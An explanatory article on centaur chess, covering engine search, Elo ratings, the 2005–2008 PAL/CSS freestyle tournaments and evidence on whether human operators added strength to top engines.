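# Centaur chess and the point at which a human stops helping a strong engine

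## What is centaur chess, and what does an Elo rating measure?

Centaur chess is chess in which a human and a computer program play together as one side. The program, called a chess engine, searches possible continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to and ranks the available moves. The human, or operator, reads this analysis and decides what to play. Choosing a move other than the engine's first choice is an override. Operators have ranged from world champions to amateurs who knew the software well, and one centaur can include several people and several engines.

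The idea of pairing humans with chess machines is older than strong engines. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in *New Scientist* in 1972 about a "consultation chess" that would do this. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he introduced a form of competition in which players and machines cooperate.

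### Advanced, freestyle and correspondence chess

Kasparov called his format advanced chess. Each player has an equally powerful computer and may consult an engine throughout the game. Kasparov played the first match in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Both used the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7.0, and each had an hour per game. They could look up past games in the database only in the third and fourth of the six games. The match ended 3–3. "In Advanced Chess, it's all over once someone gets a won position," Kasparov said afterwards, which makes sense if the engine catches the blunders that let a losing player escape. Viswanathan Anand won further events in León in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and lost to Vladimir Kramnik there in 2002.

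Freestyle chess has looser rules. Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced it with a blitz tournament in August 2004, and a series of large online events between 2005 and 2008 made it known. Within the time limit, almost any arrangement is allowed: one person with one engine, a team with several, or an engine playing alone. The name now also refers to chess from randomized starting positions without engine help, which is what TechSpot means when it describes Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player, as an advocate of freestyle chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) treats advanced chess and engine-assisted freestyle as different kinds of partnership. In advanced chess, the engine extends one player's own analysis, whereas a freestyle team coordinates several engines and people with separate roles.

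In correspondence chess, players have days for each move. The game's international federation permits engines, which ordinary tournaments ban, so a modern correspondence game is usually between two centaurs.

### How an engine chooses a move

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, divides an engine into a representation of the board, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation gives each position a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000. Traditional engines then adjusted the total for factors such as king safety, piece mobility and weak pawns.

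Such a number is crude because it doesn't account for the moves that follow, so the engine also searches ahead. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth, then evaluates the positions at the end. It works back from these positions, keeping the value that is worst for its own side when the opponent is to move and the best value when its own side is to move. The final value is that of the best move against the best defence. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

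A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. At 35 moves per position, looking four half-moves ahead (two by each side) means about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead means about 1.8 billion. Engines therefore skip most of the tree. Suppose the first move an engine examines keeps the game level, but the opponent has a reply to the second that wins the engine's queen. The engine can skip the other replies to the second move because that move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, doesn't change the result of the search, and Regan puts the effective number of moves per position at about 6 when it works well. Engines can also search moves less deeply if they looked poor in the previous round. This can bring the number below 2, so that 1.5 million positions are enough to look about 20 half-moves ahead, but the engine may miss a strong move that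 looks bad at first.

Every search has to stop somewhere, and its result ignores whatever lies just past that point. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence champion, named this the horizon effect in 1973. Engines guard against the simplest cases by searching until no captures or checks are pending. Regan gives a position in which that precaution fails. White can give up the queen for a rook, regain a queen with a knight fork and come out a bishop and a knight ahead, an advantage of 600 centipawns or more. No capture is available and Black is not in check, so the search may stop there. But Black has a quiet king move that attacks both pieces, wins one of them and draws. White can also play a series of checks first, and each check and its reply push that king move two half-moves deeper.

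Human opponents learned to exploit this by avoiding tactics and building up slow advantages whose effects lay beyond the engine's search depth. The same weakness gave centaurs a reason to divide the work. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe early advanced chess this way, with the engine calculating and checking while the human contributed strategic judgement and long-range plans.

Engines have changed a lot since then. In version 16.1, the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, replaced its hand-written evaluation entirely with neural networks, according to release notes on the chess site Lichess. They trained the current version's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela. Stockfish still searches through possible moves, but its evaluations of the positions at the end of that search now include much more of the positional knowledge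 that a human was supposed to add.

### What the rating formula says

An Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, summarises a player's results against other players with ratings. A win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as zero. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Players who score more than the sum of their expected scores gain rating points, and those who score less lose them. Turned round, the formula converts a score into a rating difference:

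$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

On the human scale, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master, and 2500 is a requirement for the grandmaster title. Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, passing Kasparov's peak of 2851. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish at around 3653, so *d* is −771 for Carlsen. His expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(771/400)), or about 1.2%, which would be roughly two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games.

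### Engines against humans since 1997

Nobody has played those hundred games. Regan counts only a few hundred games in all the notable matches between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions over some 40 years. The table lists some of the best-known matches from his compilation. The last column shows the result of applying the inverse formula to the score.

| Year | Engine | Opponent | Engine's score | Implied lead of the engine |
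|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 of 6 | −120 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½ of 6 | +58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½ of 6 | +417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 of 6 | +120 |

These leads are very rough. If Deep Blue had scored half a point less in 1997, it would have had no lead. Because there were so few games, Regan also rated the quality of the individual moves, but his estimates still had wide margins of error, at 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue in 1997 and 2985 ± 160 for Deep Fritz in 2006.

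The trend is still clear, and the hardware also became cheaper. Deep Blue was a specialised computer, but in 2006 Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost to a program on commercially available hardware in the last major match of its kind. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament, though against much weaker opposition. A good part of the later progress came from software. Regan cites an experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster.

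Since then, engines have been measured only against each other. Stockfish won the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 59 points to 41, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*. The Stockfish project released version 19 in September 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. In November 2026, the engine was rated about 3650 on one of the standard lists, for games at 15 minutes per 40 moves.

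### Why the gap is approximate

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction within the list. Comparing an engine's rating with Carlsen's requires games between engines and humans to link the two scales. As Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. One Swedish testing group calibrated its list against human results in 2000, but engines have gained many hundreds of points since then.

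Even among engines, a rating depends on the pool of players. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings from CCRL, a volunteer testing group. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on its list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and 3829 on its list for another set of starting positions. An earlier version had 3707 on the championship's own list, according to Chessdom's *New record*. Centaurs have also had separate lists. The freestyle server Infinity Chess rated the leading centaur of 2005 to 2013 at 2755. That is below Carlsen's peak, but the ratings come from different pools, so they don't show that Carlsen without an engine was stronger.

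An unaided human would lose heavily even if the 770-point gap were wrong by 200 points. Carlsen's expected score would be about 3.6% if the true gap were 200 points smaller, and about 0.4% if it were 200 points larger. But ratings from different pools are useless for a question that depends on a difference of 20 or 50 points.

Draws cause a different problem, because they can limit how far one player's rating rises above another's. Regan considers the limit case of an engine that can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, however strong. If that share is 80%, the engine scores at least 40%, so under the formula even a perfect player could lead it by only about 70 points.

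Today's engines are close to this situation. On the blitz list of CCRL (2026), Stockfish 17.1 scored 62.2% over 3,086 games and drew 74.8% of them, so it won about 24.8% and lost about 0.4%, or roughly a dozen games. It won some sixty games for each loss, yet its rating is only 76 points above that of its average opponent. If only decisive games are counted, the formula gives a lead of around 700. The forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* discusses rating engines this way, under the name WILO, for wins and losses. In ordinary Elo, a side can be clearly better and have only a small rating lead, especially at the long time limits of correspondence play.

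### How to test whether the human adds anything

It is easy to run together two claims about a team. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate them with a little notation. Let *P* be performance, *H* the human alone, *A* the machine alone and *H + A* the team. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}$$

If the first quantity is positive, there is augmentation, meaning the human does better with the machine than without it. If the second is positive, there is synergy, also called complementarity, meaning the team does better than either member alone. In an invented example with all ratings in one pool, a grandmaster rated 2700 and an engine rated 3000 perform at 2950 together. Augmentation is 250 points and synergy is minus 50, so the engine helps the grandmaster, but the team is weaker than the engine alone.

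A strong engine almost guarantees augmentation, because an operator can get the full benefit by copying every move from the screen. Comparing the team with the unaided human therefore cannot show whether the human contributes anything, and neither can comparing one team with another. In the 1998 León match, both players used Fritz and Fritz did not play alone, so the 3–3 result does not show whether there was synergy. A freestyle tournament can provide better evidence, because an engine may enter by itself and play against the centaurs.

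The relevant quantity is the centaur margin, which is the team's rating minus the rating of the same engine playing alone under the same conditions. When the engine is stronger than its operator, as every leading engine now is, the margin equals the synergy. Team and engine can play in one pool, which avoids the problem of comparing ratings from separate scales. Both sides need the same hardware and time limit, or the margin will include the advantage of a faster computer. Measuring a small margin also takes many games. If four in five games are drawn, a team that is 10 points better than its engine scores about 51.4%, and distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence takes close to a thousand games. No human team plays that many slow games under constant conditions.

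The crossover point is the engine strength at which the centaur margin falls to zero for a given operator, time limit and hardware. Ciancarini and Pareschi use a broader term, the "dynamic complementarity boundary", for the line between decisions where the combination does better and those where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. They say this line shifts with the partners' relative skill and how they divide the work. So there may be no single engine rating at which humans in general stopped being useful. The same operator may have a different crossover point with three days for a move than with three minutes.

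## Did teams of humans and engines beat engines playing alone?

Most of the early evidence comes from eight online freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored them, the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* (CSS) organised them, and the chess software company ChessBase hosted the games.

### The first PAL/CSS tournament

Entrants to the first tournament could consult engines, books, club mates and grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants from twenty countries played a qualifier at the end of May. The top eleven then joined titled players and leading computer teams in an eight-round main tournament, which 43 entrants started. Each side had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. Eight entrants went on to four-game knockout matches, with $10,000 for the winner.

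The favourites were two versions of Hydra, a machine the sponsor was developing with special-purpose chess hardware. The 32-processor machine examined about 150 million positions per second and beat Michael Adams later that month. Neither machine reached the quarter-finals of the freestyle event. The 16-processor machine, entered as Zor_champ, played with no human involvement and came 24th with 3½ points out of 8. The 32-processor machine, entered as Ares01, had some human intervention and came 16th with 4. The half-point difference is no evidence that the human helped, because Ares01 also had twice as many processors and was running a version that the team had installed two days before the event and not fully tested.

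*Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The other two were Dieb Fritz, an engine playing alone, and ZackS, an untitled team. Dieb Fritz ran on a four-processor server and lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was now the strongest chess player in the world.

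A team called ZackS won the 2005 Freestyle Chess Tournament without a grandmaster. It won the qualifier (6 out of 7) and the main tournament (6½ out of 8) by a full point each. In the final it beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They had used three ordinary computers and the engines Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind the moves. He denied it, and later drew a well-known lesson about human-machine teamwork from the result.

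ZackS's win is weaker evidence of synergy than its fame suggests. All three of ZackS's opponents in the knockout rounds were centaurs, so those matches compared one team with another, and they were also short. If half of all games are drawn, a side 100 Elo points stronger than its opponent wins a four-game match only about 69% of the time and, with tie-breaks, gets through three such rounds a little more than half the time.

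ZackS never won again. It came 63rd in the next tournament, with 4 points out of 8 (ChessBase, 2006). After six tournaments and 65 rated games, it was 33rd on the freestyle rating list. The pair still had good results, including when one or both of them shared third place under another name, but they were not consistently better than everyone else.

### The eight champions

The table lists all the winners. Most of the figures come from Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the tournaments for ChessBase and played in them as Ciron. "Engines" here means entrants that let an engine play alone. For 2005, the last column refers to the quarter-finals.

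| | Date | Champion | Type | Engines among entrants | Engines among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2005 | ZackS | centaur | – | 1 of 8 |
| 2 | April 2006 | Zor_champ (Hydra) | probably an engine | 24 of 146 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | July 2006 | Rajlich | centaur | about 30 of 100+ | 0 of 8 |
| 4 | October 2006 | Xakru | centaur | 30–50% | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | March 2007 | Flying Saucers | centaur | – | 2 of 10, both switched |
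| 6 | June 2007 | Rajlich | centaur | about half of 112 | 5 of 10 |
| 7 | September 2007 | Ibermax | centaur | – | – |
| 8 | April 2008 | Ultima | probably a centaur | – | – |

Vasik Rajlich, who won twice, was an international master (the title below grandmaster) and the programmer of Rybka, the engine that most entrants soon adopted. *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that his first winning team included the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow. Xakru was a pair of Czech correspondence players. Flying Saucers was Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician rated 2163. ChessBase's *Chess Festival in Benidorm* names Anson Williams as the captain of Ibermax. Before the eighth final, ChessBase reported that insiders believed Ultima was Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence master who later headed Infinity Chess's centaur rating list.

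Some later papers say that a centaur won every tournament, but the second seems to be an exception. Zor_champ won it, and Hydra had played under that name without a human in 2005. Nickel's preview of the 2006 final, *Freestyle tournament* (2006), lists four "pure engines" among the eight finalists and identifies the other four as centaurs. Zor_champ is not one of those centaurs, so it must have counted as an engine.

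Later, in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (October 2006) mentioned widespread rumours that Zor_champ's owner was using Hydra "in centaur style", together with other engines, but he had no details. One endgame from that autumn suggests that Zor_champ was playing without human help. Zor_champ could win with a breakthrough that engines of the time did not see, and it moved its pieces about aimlessly for more than ten moves before finding the idea. A strong human might have found it sooner, though Zor_champ was also short of time. An engine therefore probably won the second tournament without human help, but nobody has shown or ruled out that a human chose some of its moves in the final.

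### Centaurs and engines in the same field

The second tournament also came closest to a direct test, because several entrants used the same engine. In the main event in March, an unknown programmer named Vigi Varkey let Rybka 1.1 play alone on a single Pentium and scored 7½ out of 8. Rajlich, who programmed Rybka, played as a centaur with the same version and scored 6. In the April final, Rajlich came second and another unassisted Rybka came third, according to *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006). These entries did not all run on the same hardware.

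Games in that tournament were faster, at 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. The organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds for the third tournament, saying they wanted to give humans a more constructive role. About 30 engines entered it alone, and three reached the tie-breaks but none reached the final. The extra time may well have helped the humans, but Nickel (2006), in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, thought a different outcome had been equally possible.

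Engines did better overall than the list of champions suggests. They finished first in the main stage of the second, fourth and sixth tournaments. In the four tournaments with usable figures, engines made up roughly a third of the entrants and 11 of the 36 finalists, so the typical centaur was no more likely to reach a final than the typical engine. These figures are imprecise because some entrants switched between centaur and engine play during an event. In the second tournament 25 entrants switched, often because a tired operator let the engine play on alone.

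The list of champions is poor evidence by itself that centaurs were stronger, because centaurs won most of the titles but also filled most of the places in the finals. If a lottery among the finalists had decided each of the first six tournaments, engines would have won 1.3 titles on average, and they actually won one. If that winner, Zor_champ, was secretly a centaur, then engines won none, but the lottery would produce that result about 22% of the time.

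Individual games in the finals allow a better comparison. In the fourth final, two entrants, Nebula and Jazzled, let Rybka play alone. Together they took 9 of 16 points against the other eight finalists, according to the round-by-round results in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006). Centaurs still came first and second. Nickel called this a "clear, but lucky dominance", because Nebula lost its last game and would have caught Xakru with a win.

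The sixth final went better for the humans. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the field had entered as engines. Mission Control, an engine running on 32 processors, won the main event but came only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists the top four finishers as centaurs, but two of them did not play as centaurs throughout. Klosterfrau, in fourth place, did so in just two of its nine games, and Flyingfatman, in second, had also mixed centaur and engine play during the event. Without these two, the final had four centaurs and four entrants that had qualified as engines. The centaurs scored 10 out of 16 against those four entrants, with five wins, ten draws and one loss.

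The human side scored 17 points from 32 games across the two finals, if Zor_champ counts as a centaur in the fourth. That is a lead of about 22 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 75. The freestyle rating list after six tournaments is also inconclusive. Varkey's unassisted Rybka was first with 2754 and Rajlich's team second with 2740, but Varkey's rating was based on only 15 games.

One pattern favours centaurs. The three engines that won main tournaments scored 20½ out of 24 in them, but only 12 out of 25 in the finals. Some decline was inevitable, because the opposition was stronger and the winner of a large open event has probably been a little lucky. But teams in a final also knew their opponents in advance and could prepare for them. Looking back in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) wrote that the results had favoured centaurs and that their superiority was greater in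 round-robin finals, where everyone plays everyone, than in open tournaments with pairings at short notice.

Mission Control's first game in the final shows how this could work. Flyingfatman steered it into a sharp, heavily analysed opening, then played a fairly new move that was not in Mission Control's opening book, the file of stored moves that an engine plays without calculating. Rybka kept playing quickly when it needed to search for longer. It detected a sacrifice too late because the move had been beyond its search depth, and it resigned after 26 moves. In the fifth tournament, both engine-only qualifiers switched to centaur play for the final. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, took this as a sign that they did not trust Rybka to play automatically against specially prepared opponents.

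### Arno Nickel against Hydra

Nickel played Hydra, the strongest engine of the time, by correspondence. He beat an older version in both games of a match that lasted about six months, then drew a third game against the 32-processor version. That game took five months and ended in December 2005. His peak rating in ordinary chess was only 2128, so he would have had little chance against Hydra without a computer.

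Nickel could consult other engines and had days to think about each move. His 2½ points out of 3 show that a centaur could beat a very powerful machine at this speed, but it is unclear how much of the result was due to Nickel himself, because the engines he used never played Hydra under the same conditions without him. There were also only two decisive games, and a player exactly as strong as Hydra would win both of them one time in four.

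### Regan's study of move quality

Results depend on opponents and luck, so Regan compared the moves instead. An early version of this work informed the economist Tyler Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over*. The later version, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, uses Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments. Regan compares 850 freestyle performances, each with at least 100 moves, with 849 engine performances from the same years. Of the engine performances, 425 come from international computer competitions and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines.

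His first measure is move matching, the percentage of moves that are the same as Stockfish's first choice. The second is average error. If $v_i^*$ is the value that Stockfish gives to its own choice in position $i$, and $v_i$ is the value it gives to the move actually played, then over $N$ positions

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^* - v_i\right)$$

Regan excludes positions where one side is ahead by more than three pawns. A third measure scales errors by how unbalanced the position is, because players make larger raw errors once either side leads by as little as half a pawn.

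Freestyle entrants contributed half of the performances but took 8 of the top 10 places on move matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Chance cannot plausibly explain a share so far above half. On both error measures, however, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

Matching rate and average error can disagree because matching counts every different move equally, however slightly worse it is. For example, a hypothetical team that matches Stockfish on 70% of its moves and loses 0.05 pawns on each of the others has an average error of 0.015 pawns. An engine that matches on only 60% but loses 0.02 pawns on each of the others has a lower average error, 0.008 pawns. In positions with several almost equal moves, a high matching rate may mean that a player tends to choose the same one as Stockfish, not that the player is stronger.

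The choice of analysing engine matters for the same reason. Regan's original study used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had consulted earlier versions of Rybka, so they could score well simply by following an engine closely related to the one used to grade them. Using Stockfish 4 reduces this problem, because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed in 2005–2008, but may not remove it. A team that compares several engines will tend to choose moves that most of them rate highly. Another engine is then likely to favour the same moves, even where a different move would have been just as good.

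Stockfish also had much less time than the players, rarely more than 20 seconds per move, so it could count a good move as an error if the player had seen further. Regan replies that a weaker judge can still rank players, much as a net can compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most slip through. His argument is reasonable for overall quality, but Stockfish was most likely to misjudge deep strategic moves, which were supposed to be the human's speciality.

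The comparison doesn't isolate centaurs, because the freestyle data cover complete tournaments, including the many entrants that let an engine play alone. Freestyle also compares poorly on error because of the CEGT matches, which did much better on these measures than the other computer events too. Part of the CEGT advantage may come from thinking time, since those games gave each side two hours for the first 40 moves, compared with about 70 minutes in most PAL/CSS games.

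### How strong is the case for synergy?

Entrants also used different hardware, which sometimes favoured the humans. Rajlich lent Nielsen a powerful computer for both the fourth and fifth finals, and Nielsen said after the fourth that he would not have had much chance without the extra hardware. Better machines did not guarantee success, as the results of both Hydra and Mission Control showed. But when a centaur with a borrowed four-core machine finishes ahead of an unassisted Rybka, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the person.

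The engines playing alone also had some human help. People chose their settings and built their opening books, and Nebula's book often covered the first 25 moves. The tournaments therefore compared humans who intervened during the game with humans who did all their work beforehand. Accidents also decided some games. One finalist in the third tournament spoiled two games by dropping a piece on the wrong square with the mouse, and automatic engines sometimes crashed or lost their connections.

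The entrants had also selected themselves. The teams that kept coming back often had years of practice working with engines, and their results may not hold for an ordinary player, or even for a grandmaster. At the second tournament, only two of about thirty titled players reached the final. The organisers also wanted humans to matter and adjusted the time limit accordingly.

The best teams were probably still stronger than engines playing alone. Centaurs won at least six of the eight tournaments, they did better when they could prepare, and the matching figures suggest that freestyle play differed from engine play. But the evidence is only moderate, and it concerns skilled operators with about an hour per game. The size of the advantage is unknown, because the games from the two finals are compatible with anything from a loss of 50 Elo points to a gain of nearly 100. Nobody ran a controlled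 match, with the human's overrides as the only difference between the two sides, while teams were still likely to be stronger than engines alone.

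## What did the human contribute to the team?

Operators prepared openings before the game. During the game they decided which moves the engines should examine, played promising lines forward on the screen, compared engines that disagreed and chose how long to spend on each move. They also used what they knew about the opponent. Most descriptions of this work come from successful players, so they are better evidence of what operators did than of how much it helped.

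### Preparing the opening

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, the amateurs who won the first PAL/CSS tournament as ZackS, explained their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They said extensive opening preparation was one of their main strengths, and the third game of their final against Vladimir Dobrov shows what it involved.

Both earlier games had ended in draws. In the first, Dobrov had defended with the Najdorf, a sharp and heavily analysed opening, using a move order that ZackS had no good answer to. The pair concluded that he had prepared for them specifically. When he chose the Najdorf again in the third game, they switched to a backup line, the Sozin, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the ChessBase server. On move 7 Stephen moved a bishop instead of castling as he normally would. Because Dobrov rarely played the Najdorf, Stephen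 expected him to give the most common reply, which Stephen had studied most, and Dobrov did. On move 16 ZackS played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. Opening books listed the position as fine for Black, because White usually retreated a bishop there. With 15 seconds added for each move, ZackS now had about 62 minutes left and Dobrov had about 54.

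ZackS chose the moves by guessing that Dobrov had prepared for the first line and would answer the seventh move without much thought. An engine's opening book could have contained the same moves, but the engine had no basis for either guess.

Preparation also gave operators far more time for analysis than any engine had during a game. Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth tournament as Flying Saucers, had spent months on one line of the Najdorf and reached it in the first round of the final. He gave up a rook for a bishop, a move he believed no engine would find or like, and his opponents at first wondered whether his mouse had slipped. Engines initially put White about half a pawn ahead in the resulting positions, but the advantage tended to disappear with further analysis. Nielsen already knew this, while his opponents had to discover it during the game. They spent 20 minutes on one move, which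 left them with about 25 minutes against his full hour, and they resigned after his 37th move.

### Choosing which moves to examine

Once a game went beyond their preparation, Cramton and Stephen drew up a short list of candidate moves, usually three or fewer. Some came from their own experience of similar positions and others from agreement among the engines. They then analysed different lines separately. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

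This procedure sometimes led them to override the engines, as on move 23 of the third Dobrov game. ZackS had White and was a pawn ahead. Almost every engine's first choice was 23.h3, a small pawn move in front of White's king. The pair considered it for some time, then played 23.Qe3, which brought the queen back to the centre. They thought Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that with White's queen on e3 he would first have to move his own queen to a worse square. Dobrov moved his queen, ZackS played h3 on the next move, and Dobrov then advanced a central pawn. He resigned after White's 58th move.

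The human contributed a plan, which the pair used to choose between moves that the engines compared only by score. The plan's value is unclear. The override mostly changed the order of two moves, and the position was still difficult afterwards. Four moves later, Fritz 8 rated Black's position slightly better, and almost any engine could show a forced win for White only after Black's 34th move. ZackS might also have won with 23.h3.

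There is broader evidence that operators changed the course of their games. In *Human and computer preferences at chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou compared large sets of games by humans and computers and found that humans tend to steer towards positions with fewer reasonable options and an earlier resolution, even when they play in a team with a computer. The human's preference still affects the team's play, though not necessarily in a useful way.

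### Looking past the engine's horizon

Cramton and Stephen also claimed they could get past the horizon effect. To do this, the operator enters a few plausible moves on the analysis board, and the engine starts its search from the later position. Nickel gives a detailed example from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a tournament with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move.

In round 9, Erdogan Günes ("Erdo") had Black against William Fuller ("Takker") and was attacking White's king. His main options on move 34 were 34...Ra4, which led to an exchange of queens and an equal rook ending, and 34...Qh4+, a check that continued the attack. Several engines scored both moves at or near 0.00, meaning equality. Günes spent three and a half minutes, trusted the scores and played 34...Ra4.

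The check would have won. After the natural moves 35.Ke2 Rg3 36.Nxc7, Black has the quiet pawn move 36...h2, which lets White capture a rook in the corner but gives Black two pawns so close to promotion that White can't stop them. The benefit appears only about ten moves later, so an engine that stops searching too early counts the lost rook and misses most of the compensation.

Nickel tested how long engines needed to find the idea from the original position. On a four-core computer, Stockfish DD took 3 minutes and Komodo about 7. Houdini 4 took 80 minutes, and even then it gave Black an advantage of only 0.07 pawns. Rybka 4, by then an old engine, needed 5 minutes, and Deep Fritz 14 needed 11.

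Nickel then entered the four half-moves from 34...Qh4+ to 36.Nxc7 and let Stockfish continue from there. After about half a minute it showed 36...h2, with Black more than a pawn ahead, and half a minute later the advantage was 2.18 pawns. Stockfish had searched 29 half-moves from the new position, or 33 from the original one, close to the 35 it had needed without help. Entering the four half-moves made the search roughly six times faster, because Stockfish no longer had to examine the alternatives to them.

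Skipping alternatives helps only if they don't matter, so an operator who finds a win after 36.Nxc7 still has to go back and check White's other options on moves 35 and 36. Engines store positions they have already evaluated. When the operator returns to the original position, the engine can use the deeper scores and may rank the moves differently.

A good operator could therefore have found a winning attack within a few minutes instead of settling for a level ending. Günes had the computing power to do this, but he took several scores near zero to mean that the position was level, when they could also have meant that no engine had searched far enough. He then spent his time on the ending. When two moves have equal scores and one of them keeps an attack going, it is usually worth playing that one forward before simplifying. While Günes was thinking, his opponent, Fuller, watched Komodo analyse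 the check and realised how strong it was.

The example is less favourable to humans than it may seem, because Stockfish found the winning move by itself in three minutes, less time than Günes spent. If he had let Stockfish run alone on a similar computer and played its first choice, he might well have won. A skilled operator would have saved about two minutes with Stockfish and perhaps more than an hour with Houdini.

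### Choosing between engines

Different engines had different weaknesses, so many operators ran several. In 2014, 21 of the 30 participants in the Freestyle Battle answered a survey about their software. Of these, 18 used Stockfish, 14 used Houdini and 12 used Komodo. According to Nickel, players typically valued Stockfish for its deep calculation, Houdini for its balanced positional judgement and Komodo for its knowledge of endgames. When the engines disagreed, the operator knew to look more closely, but Günes found that their agreement was less informative.

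Nielsen used only one engine in the fifth final because he thought knowing its tendencies mattered more than having a second engine's analysis. He ran two copies of Rybka. The copy on a fast computer searched deeper and showed only the best line. The copy on a slower computer listed two to four alternatives, which showed him how many other moves were worth checking.

An earlier game in that tournament supports him. The position looked like a certain draw, but Nielsen had a potential extra pawn on one side of the board, and he knew that Rybka evaluated pawn endings poorly when they were still many moves away. He looked for a way to trade off the other pieces and found a surprising rook check that did it. None of the engines he tested showed the check's value within a reasonable time. His opponent could have forced a draw but went wrong two moves after Nielsen had seen the idea, and Nielsen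 won the pawn ending. He could do this without calculating better than Rybka because he knew which of its scores to distrust.

### Time and opponents

A human operator can use more time on the decisions that seem most important, whereas an engine playing alone divides its time by a formula. Nielsen once took more than 29 minutes over his 15th move, and he believed that using time early was usually worthwhile. Big swings were rare at this level, so by the early middlegame the likely results were often a win or a draw for one side. In the third Dobrov game, ZackS similarly used its lead on the clock to find out which plans worked in the new position.

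The same freedom could also lead to bad results. In an earlier match, Cramton and Stephen had expected to play Volkov and learned only minutes beforehand that they would face Rentner2. They had wanted to prepare for his favourite line against the Sicilian but had no time. In the second game they could not reach a clear conclusion about one reply, chose another and were soon in a position Cramton thought was probably lost. In the third they had the better position but argued over how to continue, missed the best move and lost their advantage. They changed their defence for the fourth game and won it.

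Players could also use their knowledge of engines against an opponent who relied on one. In the fifth final, ZackS had White against Nielsen and advanced a pawn towards Nielsen's king. Rybka was known to overrate such advances, and Nielsen suspected that its favourable score had misled his opponent. He had checked the advance several moves earlier and found nothing to fear. He answered with a counterattack in the centre and eventually won.

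In *How technology is changing our minds* (ChessBase, 2013), an excerpt from his book, the journalist Clive Thompson writes that Cramton and Stephen chose moves with low engine scores when they thought these would rattle their opponents. Cramton and Stephen's own report contains no clear example of this. They did try to predict Dobrov's choices in the opening, but they explained 23.Qe3 by the demands of the position.

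### Did a better process beat better chess players?

ZackS's victory became famous largely through Kasparov's 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers had outweighed both the chess understanding of grandmasters and the faster hardware of other entrants. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

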